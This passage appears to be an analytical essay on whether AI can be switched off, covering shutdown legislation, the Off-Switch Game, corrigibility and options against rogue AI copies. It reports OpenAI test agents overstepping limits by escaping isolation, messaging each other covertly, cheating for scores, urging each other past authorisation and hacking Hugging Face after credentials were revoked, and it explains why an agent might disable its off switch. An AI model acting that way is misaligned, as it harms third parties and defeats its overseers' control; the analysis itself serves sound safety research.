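The US bill would probably not cover a company that only publishes a model's weights, because it applies to companies that offer access through an API, a hosted service or something similar. A large cloud company that hosts an open-weight model could be covered if it earned enough from doing so. The department could then order that company to stop, but not smaller hosts that offered the same model. When the department updates the bill's definitions, it must consider how developers make weights available, so later rules might cover more companies.

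Rep. Ted Lieu has justified the "AI Kill Switch" bill mainly by pointing to hosted models, which a shutdown order can reach most easily. He cites hacks by advanced "closed-weight models" in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

Article 93 of the EU AI Act applies more directly to open-weight models. The Act exempts many of them from some duties, but it doesn't exempt models that pose systemic risk, and it covers foreign developers that put their models on the EU market. The Commission could therefore ask a Chinese developer to stop offering a model there. Copies people had already downloaded would keep working, inside and outside the EU.

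A provider can also lose control of a closed model if a customer runs it on separate systems. In March 2026, during a legal dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude, US government lawyers argued that the company might disable or alter the model during military operations. Anthropic denied that it had the access to do so. If Anthropic was right, it could not have cut off the military even if it had wanted to, because it did not run the machines.

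### Objections to a shutdown power

Critics of a government shutdown power can point to the risk of abuse. Under the House bill, the same department would decide that an incident had occurred, choose the response and hear the first appeal. Some of the triggers require no harm, so a model that concealed one minor action from a monitoring system could count as an incident. A hostile official could look for such an action to justify intervening. Christakis leaves open the possibility that the June order owed more to the administration's feud with Anthropic than to any real danger.

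Supporters reply that governments will intervene in an emergency whether or not a law specifies how. Lieu argues that there are currently no defined thresholds and no options between inaction and a worldwide shutdown, and that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." His bill would require the department to report every order to Congress and would let companies appeal to a court. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, provided a law sets out a fair and transparent process.

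This is a good reply, but the bill is weaker than Lieu suggests. He describes shutdown as a last resort, but the text requires only that the response be proportionate, not that the department try milder measures first. The bill also leaves export controls in place. A demonstrated way around a model's safeguards would probably not be a covered incident if no harm resulted, so an administration that wanted to repeat the June order would still have to use export controls.

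Paul objected that a broad requirement could affect search engines and medical software throughout the economy. The House bill avoids most of this with its thresholds for computing costs and revenue. But the bill also covers products that incorporate a large model, so a very successful medical app could still fall under it.

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates prefers mandatory monitoring to shutdown. Giella quotes his view that AI systems are "not yet at the point" of seizing computers and resisting shutdown. The thefts of API access partly support him, since the victims took much longer to notice the misuse than to cancel the key. But monitoring can't replace shutdown, because a company that detects a dangerous system still has to be able to stop it.

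A central shutdown mechanism can also be a single point of failure. Suppose 5,000 hospitals use one model to help sort urgent cases. A mistaken order to shut down the model would affect all of them at once, whereas a false alarm in one hospital's own system would affect only that hospital. An intruder who gained control of the mechanism could also cut off all 5,000 deliberately. The House bill would have the department consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend saving shutdown for the clearest emergencies. These precautions make a mistake less likely, but a mistake would still affect just as many people.

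Foreign customers have another reason to worry, because they cannot vote out the government that cuts them off. The British member of parliament Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe described AI as infrastructure, like electricity, that others could unplug. In *Dependence Day?* (2026), published three days after the order, the French AI and Digital Council called the order a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal.

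Christakis answers that the order was not aimed at Europe. Americans lost the models too, and the government seems to have been content with that. He still criticises the focus on nationality, since it would have cut off a French hospital's cyber defenders while leaving an American criminal with access. Christakis rebuts the accusation of hostility, but a hospital that loses its model has the same problem whatever the motive.

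### Backup plans

Customers who think they might lose access have a reason to prepare. After the House bill appeared, *First Take*, from the research company Gartner, advised businesses to build AI systems that can switch to another company's model or to an open-source model on their own servers. It warned that their customers and insurers would increasingly ask what they would do if their AI provider had to shut down.

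Backups make a withdrawal less harmful. Suppose a model completes 80 of a customer's 100 daily tasks and a backup could complete 60. If the model is withdrawn, a customer with the backup loses 20 tasks a day instead of 80. If 700 of 1,000 such customers have a backup, the total loss falls from 80,000 tasks a day to 38,000. A provider or government that expects less damage should be more willing to cut access, so backups make the fifth premise easier to satisfy.

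Backup models also make a withdrawal less complete. If a model was withdrawn because of a dangerous ability, customers who switch to a similar model may keep much of that ability. Anthropic said that GPT-5.5, which stayed on sale, could find the same software flaws that had prompted the order against Fable 5. A backup on a customer's own servers is even harder to withdraw.

Misusers already have reasons to look for substitutes, but lawful customers have far more money to spend on them. If thousands of businesses pay for open-weight models and for software that makes switching easy, both will probably improve, and criminals can use them too. The fifth premise then becomes more likely to hold, but the fourth, that no adequate substitute exists, becomes less likely.

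The same could happen between countries. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan that using this power alone might give the United States more leverage in the short term but encourage its allies to depend less on American AI later. In early June, the European Commission had already proposed a law intended to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years.

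So far there is more evidence of plans than of customers leaving. Under the Commission's proposals, only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* cites the French company Thales, which formed a partnership with Google Cloud in May, but that was before the June order and does not show how Thales reacted to it. Large companies cannot replace a cloud supplier in a few weeks, and many European customers will remain dependent on American providers for years even if they have decided to leave.

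## What this means for the claim that AI can be switched off

The off-switch argument rests on the fact that an AI system is a program running on a computer. The computer needs electricity and usually a network connection, and people control both. If the system does something dangerous, they can cut it off, repair it and restart it, so they don't have to foresee every fault. This reasoning works for most software, and it worked for the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI began to reverse after three days.

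In his 1951 radio talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Alan Turing said that machines might one day think more intelligently than people, and that people might keep them subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". He did not predict that this would work, and he thought that even if it did, people should feel greatly humbled as a species.

In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that an off switch would fail against a superintelligent system, because the system would already have thought of the switch and taken steps against it. It would do so even without a wish to stay alive, because being turned off would stop it from achieving the objective people had given it. Russell compares switching off such a system to beating AlphaGo, the champion Go program, which nobody can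 do "just by putting stones on the right squares".

His usual illustration is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. *Fetch The Coffee!* quotes a version from a debate with Yann LeCun and other AI researchers, in which there is a small chance that a human will switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the human. If fetching the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of a switch-off is 1%, leaving the human alone is worth 0.99 and pressing the button is worth 1. The robot's best plan therefore includes pressing the button, however small the chance of a switch-off.

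The arithmetic is right, but it assumes no penalty for pressing the button. If the designers set a penalty of 0.02, the robot would leave the human alone, because 0.98 is less than 0.99. But it would press the button as soon as the chance of a switch-off rose above 2%, so a small penalty would stop working just when people had become likely to use the switch.

Russell's argument is about a machine that resists shutdown. Past revocations of API access give a different reason to doubt that AI can be switched off, because in most of those cases the model did not resist. The misuse continued because nobody had noticed it or because the misuser had another API key.

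### The Off-Switch Game

Some people had argued that a machine would resist being switched off only if somebody programmed it to preserve itself, while others expected almost any goal to produce resistance. Russell and three co-authors had already put this dispute into mathematical form in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which models a robot and a human who has an off switch. The robot tries to do what is best for the human but is unsure what that is.

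The robot moves first. It can act without asking the human, propose the action and wait for an answer, or switch itself off.

| Robot's choice | Value if the human would allow the action | Value if the human would press the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | Whatever the action is worth | Whatever the action is worth |
| Proposes the action and waits | Whatever the action is worth | 0 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

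Suppose an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 2 (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10). If it waits, a rational human who knows what the action is worth will allow a good action and stop a bad one, so the expected value is 6 (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0). Waiting gains 4, which is the expected harm the human prevents.

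Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by waiting for the human to decide, provided the human is rational. It does strictly better when it thinks the action could turn out well or badly, because it learns from the human's decision. Such a robot has a reason to keep its off switch working, even without a rule requiring it to obey.

The result depends on the robot being unsure how much its action is worth. A robot that is certain an action is worth +10 scores 10 by acting. If it waits for a human who wrongly stops 1% of good actions, it scores 9.9 on average, so it does better by bypassing the switch. The coffee robot is in much the same position because it treats its goal as certain.

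Human error can also outweigh the benefit of asking. Suppose, for simplicity, that the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is worth 6 − 10e. If the human is wrong 10% of the time, that is 5, and at 40% it is 2, the same as acting at once. Above 40%, the robot does better if it ignores the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not give the child an off switch.

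The original calculations for the off-switch game assume that people err mostly when little is at stake and that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops both assumptions as usually unrealistic. It shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics, whatever the robot's beliefs and the pattern of human error.

The original game also assumes that the switch always works, so whenever the human presses it, the action does not happen and the value is 0. The published model can be extended, for illustration, with a probability p that pressing the switch stops the action. With the same numbers as before, waiting is then worth 2 + 4p. A perfect switch gives 6, one that works half the time gives 4, and one that never works gives 2, which is no better than having no switch.

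The robot still has no reason to bypass an unreliable switch, because waiting is worth at least as much as acting at once for every value of p. But an unreliable switch protects the human less, and the more dangerous the system, the more reliable its switch must be for the off-switch argument to make it tolerable. If the bad outcome is worth −100 instead of −10, waiting is worth 6 − 40(1 − p), which is negative unless p is at least 0.85, so with a less reliable switch it would be better to leave the robot off. If the bad outcome is worth −1,000, p must be at least 0.985.

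We cannot estimate p from the revocation record, because it mostly concerns people evading a provider. But the record does show that owning the machines is not enough to bring p close to 1. In the earlier example, a user's keys last eight hours and take 30 minutes to replace, so revocation keeps the user out only 6% of the time.

### A system's willingness to stop

Whether a system will let people stop it is a separate problem from whether the switch works. Researchers call a system corrigible if it does not resist correction or shutdown. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares and colleagues looked for a way to adjust an agent's goals so that it would let people switch it off but otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Soares's group found that the agent could at best be indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

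The coffee robot shows why it is hard to do better than making an AI indifferent to being switched off. Suppose that coffee is worth 10 to the robot, and the designers compensate it whenever somebody switches it off. If the compensation is 9, the robot loses 1 by being switched off, so it has a reason to disable the switch. If the compensation is 11, the robot has a reason to get itself switched off, perhaps by alarming people. Only compensation of exactly 10 removes both incentives, and even then the robot has no reason to repair a broken switch.

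The Off-Switch Game gives the robot a reason to keep its off switch, because the human's decision whether to use it is useful evidence. But the paper assumes that the robot's goal is already to serve the human. Designers would first have to give it that goal, and whether they can is a large part of what worries them.

Corrigibility and a reliable switch protect against different failures. Even a fully corrigible system will keep running if nobody realises it is doing harm. If people can cut the power before a system can prevent them, it may still stop even if it resists shutdown.

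### Three situations that the argument merges

People use the off-switch argument for at least three different situations:

- A person misuses a hosted model. Switching off means revoking that person's access.
- A model misbehaves on its provider's own machines. Switching off means stopping the programs that run it.
- A copy of a model runs on machines the provider does not control. Switching off means finding those machines and stopping every one.

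The five premises of the revocation argument apply to all of these cases with small changes. When a model misbehaves on its own, a "return" means the model regains access it had lost, and a "substitute" is another model that can carry on its work. For an outside copy, the relevant substitute is another computer that can run it.

| Premise | Person misusing a hosted model | Model on its provider's machines | Copy on other machines |
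|---|---|---|---|
| The harm depends on something the provider controls | Often, until the user has a finished program | Yes, except for programs the model has left elsewhere | No |
| Somebody notices in time | Sometimes within hours, sometimes after months | The provider has the records but may misread them | Nobody can see all the copies |
| There is no quick return | Often false, because of new keys and resellers | True only if the provider closes the routes the model used | False if one copy survives and can make more |
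| There is no adequate substitute | False within months for most abilities | False if another of the provider's models can carry on | Depends on how many computers can run the model |
| Somebody is willing to act | Usually, for a single account | More likely for a test than for a popular product | Many owners or governments would have to act |

Corrigibility, a model's willingness to be corrected or shut down, hardly matters when a person misuses a hosted model. The model stops answering that person's requests as soon as the provider cancels the API key, and the person, not the model, tries to regain access. Corrigibility may not help much with a copy running outside the provider's control either. A copy that accepts correction from whoever runs it will accept it from a thief, who can also retrain it.

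Some AI agents seem to belong to two of these groups. CLOSEDQUORUM, for example, is designed to act by itself on a victim's computer, but providers can still cut it off from the hosted models that direct it. An agent like this is much harder to stop if it brings its own model or finds one on the victim's machine.

A provider has the most power over a model that runs on its own machines, and it does not have to work out which customer is responsible for the misuse. If the claim that AI can be switched off fails in this case, it is unlikely to hold in others.

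### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the hosting platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, was mainly responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI was running both models with reduced safeguards, in isolated test environments inside its research network, to measure how well they could hack.

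The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Many instances of the research model worked on the tasks as separate agents. They found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet, though OpenAI had tried to prevent both, and some then looked for the answers on other companies' systems. Of the tasks they discussed in their messages, 93% were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved.

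The dates in OpenAI's technical report show how many chances the company had to stop them.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents get unauthorised internet access, and around this time an internal team notices some of it |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to one of the tests, but they decide not to stop it |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
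| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face |
| 19 July | Another alert starts the investigation that uncovers the agents' activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |
| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down this family of models and locked its weights |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and stops one more version |

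The alert of 19 July came eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face began. The agents had needed less than 13 hours to get from a single server there to administrative access across several groups of servers, so OpenAI took about 15 times as long to detect the break-in as the agents took to gain that access. Counting from 26 May, the agents used the internet without authorisation for 55 days before OpenAI understood how serious it was.

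According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face, not OpenAI, ended the intrusion into Hugging Face. It shut the models out two days after the break-in, before it knew where they came from. The agents continued to attack OpenAI's own systems until 19 July. OpenAI then stopped the tests, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it.

In this case, the models misbehaved on their provider's own machines. The agents ran a small program on Hugging Face's servers, but agents at OpenAI directed it. Shutting down the model left the program without instructions, so the harm depended on something OpenAI controlled.

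The other premises were less well supported. OpenAI had alerts and detailed records, and one team had seen some of the agents' messages in May, but the people who responded on 5 July did not know about the messages or understand their significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. METR's staff had similarly overlooked signs that their key had been stolen.

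Revoking the agents' credentials had little lasting effect. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to reach the internet. The virologists' platform took longer to regain access after Anthropic's ban, but its operator had to find new accounts, whereas OpenAI had restarted its own model before it knew all the ways agents could reach the internet.

Stopping one model would not have been enough either. On 19 July, agents using a different internal model found keys the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI therefore had to shut down the model and also clean its systems, much as METR had to replace its key and also clean its server.

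OpenAI was willing to act once it understood the danger, even though this meant delaying the training of its most advanced models. It had been less willing on 27 June, although stopping a test would have affected no customers. Staff apparently did not think the activity was serious enough. A provider would probably need even stronger evidence to shut down a product that many businesses depended on.

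The incident also shows that real systems can differ from the robot in the Off-Switch Game, which asks the human when it is unsure. One of OpenAI's agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but the attack went ahead. The agents sometimes waited for permission from one another instead of from a human. When one hesitated over running unauthorised code at Hugging Face, another told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

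The incident gives some support to Russell's argument, since an ordinary goal led the agents past limits that people had set. But OpenAI identifies four causes: cheating to get a better score, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. It does not list self-preservation. The incident is good evidence that a provider can be slow to switch a model off, but much weaker evidence that a model will resist being switched off.

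OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the behaviour, and it may well be right. But companies need to test models with some safeguards off to learn what the models can do. During those tests, they must rely more on the remaining defences, including the ability to stop a model quickly.

A few months earlier, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the models plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one but could not make it highly robust.

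METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company had made it a high priority to shut it down. The July incident is consistent with this. OpenAI's investigators found the activity and stopped it within days, but it had gone on for weeks before they made that effort.

METR's judgement about March may no longer hold, because it expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months. Its conclusions are also limited because the companies took part voluntarily. They could withdraw without anyone announcing it and could remove their non-public information from the report. METR says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions.

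### Options against a copy that has spread

Revoking API access does not stop a model running on someone else's machines. Some researchers, including Clymer, Wijk and Barnes of METR in 2024, have described rogue replication, in which an AI system spreads copies of itself over the internet and coordinates them. Vermeer's 2025 paper for the US research organisation RAND, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers what the United States could do about an extreme version of this.

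Vermeer assumes that the AI has spread around the world, or soon will, that it poses an imminent and catastrophic threat, and that it may be able to survive without people to maintain its machines. He considers only measures that could have a global effect and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice, so he leaves out local ones, such as cutting the power to a data centre.

The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that their electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. One explosion would produce a strong enough pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then, many computers might survive, because a windowless building with metal walls can weaken the pulse tenfold.

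Vermeer lists four conditions for this attack to make sense. The pulses would have to damage enough of the right equipment, and the United States would need enough suitable weapons. The attack would also have to hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight back, even though it might destroy much of the electricity grid. Finally, other nuclear powers would have to refrain from retaliating against what looked exactly like a first strike. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all four conditions would be met.

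Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but still very harmful, because hospitals, banks and power companies depend on it. Vermeer considers three ways of doing this.

- The large networks that form the internet's backbone could stop announcing routes to one another. The US government would need control of nearly all of them at once, and most are probably based abroad.
- The operators of the 13 root servers at the top of the domain name system could shut them down. Nine of the 12 operators are based in the United States. But stored copies of the records would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use numerical addresses instead of names.
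- People could physically disconnect the sites where networks meet and the cables under the sea. There are more than 1,000 of these sites and more than 600 active or planned cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest sites and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but not all of it.

None of these would remove the AI from the machines it had already reached. People would still have to find and delete the copies, and organise that work without the internet.

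The last option is to use other AI against the rogue AI. One kind of program would spread to the same computers and use up processing power that the rogue AI needs. Another would find copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Vermeer thinks these tools are relatively more likely to work, but they do not exist yet and might get out of control themselves. If people restricted the deleting program tightly enough to keep it safe, it might be too weak to stop the rogue AI.

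Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work against an AI that has already spread around the world, and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning with other countries before a crisis. His study is preliminary and examines an extreme scenario, so its conclusion should not be applied to every outside copy. If investigators know that a stolen model is running in one data centre, they can ask the centre's owner to turn the machines off, or cut the power. Vermeer prefers such measures whenever people can identify specific targets.

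Finding those targets may be the hardest part. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who was responsible emerged as a key need. This was much easier in the July incident because both companies were willing to cooperate. Even so, it took OpenAI four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in to discover that its own models might be involved.

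### A botnet that needs a data centre

Botnets are the best-documented example of unauthorised software running on many people's machines, and some lessons from them apply to shutting down misused AI. Defenders would again have to close every backup channel and clean the machines.

But a bot is a small program that can run on a household device, whereas one copy of Kimi K3 needs about 18 specialised chips. Hardly any of the 17 million devices in the Dutch botnet could have run it. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, one copy would cost $36 an hour and 1,000 copies about $860,000 a day.

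Somebody would have to pay this bill, or the AI would have to steal the money or the computing power. Vermeer expects that a rogue AI would have to scrounge for computing power among scattered devices while fighting their defences, whereas people could devote whole data centres to stopping it. Investigators would also know where to look, because the AI would need specialised chips that relatively few companies rent out in large numbers. Each of those companies could check which customers were running a particular model.

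This advantage is much greater against thousands of copies than against one. At the same assumed price, a single copy could run for three weeks on about $18,000 worth of stolen computing power. METR's thief used about 33 times as much in the same period before anyone noticed. Cloud companies would therefore need to watch for small thefts as well as large ones.

To escape a shutdown, a large model could hand over its work to a smaller one that fits on a home computer, but the smaller model would be weaker and might behave differently. Finding and shutting down large copies could therefore at least reduce what the AI was able to do. As small models improve, that reduction will matter less for any given task.

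The AI also has an advantage over botnets, which run fixed software and rely on people to plan. Defenders could therefore predict Conficker's domain names, and old copies of Sality kept the weakness that ended it. A capable model might notice what defenders had done and try something else, as OpenAI's agents did within about a day of resuming work.

Arrests and lost profits also helped to end several botnets. They could still work against a criminal running the copy, but the police would have no one to arrest if the model ran without an operator. It is also unclear whether such a model would stop when its costs exceeded its income, as the operators of ZeroAccess apparently did.

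Agents that can plan may still coordinate badly. OpenAI found that its agents divided up work and shared discoveries but also interfered with one another. One complained that others were blocking its work and had ignored requests to pause. Thousands of copies on unreliable machines might have more trouble cooperating, especially if defenders kept breaking the connections between them.

The model's developer would have one advantage over the people who fight botnets, because it would usually have the same weights as the outside copies. It could run its own copies in isolation and study where they tried to go and how they reacted to each defence. These tests would be less useful if the outside copies had kept notes from weeks of being pursued, or if somebody had retrained them.
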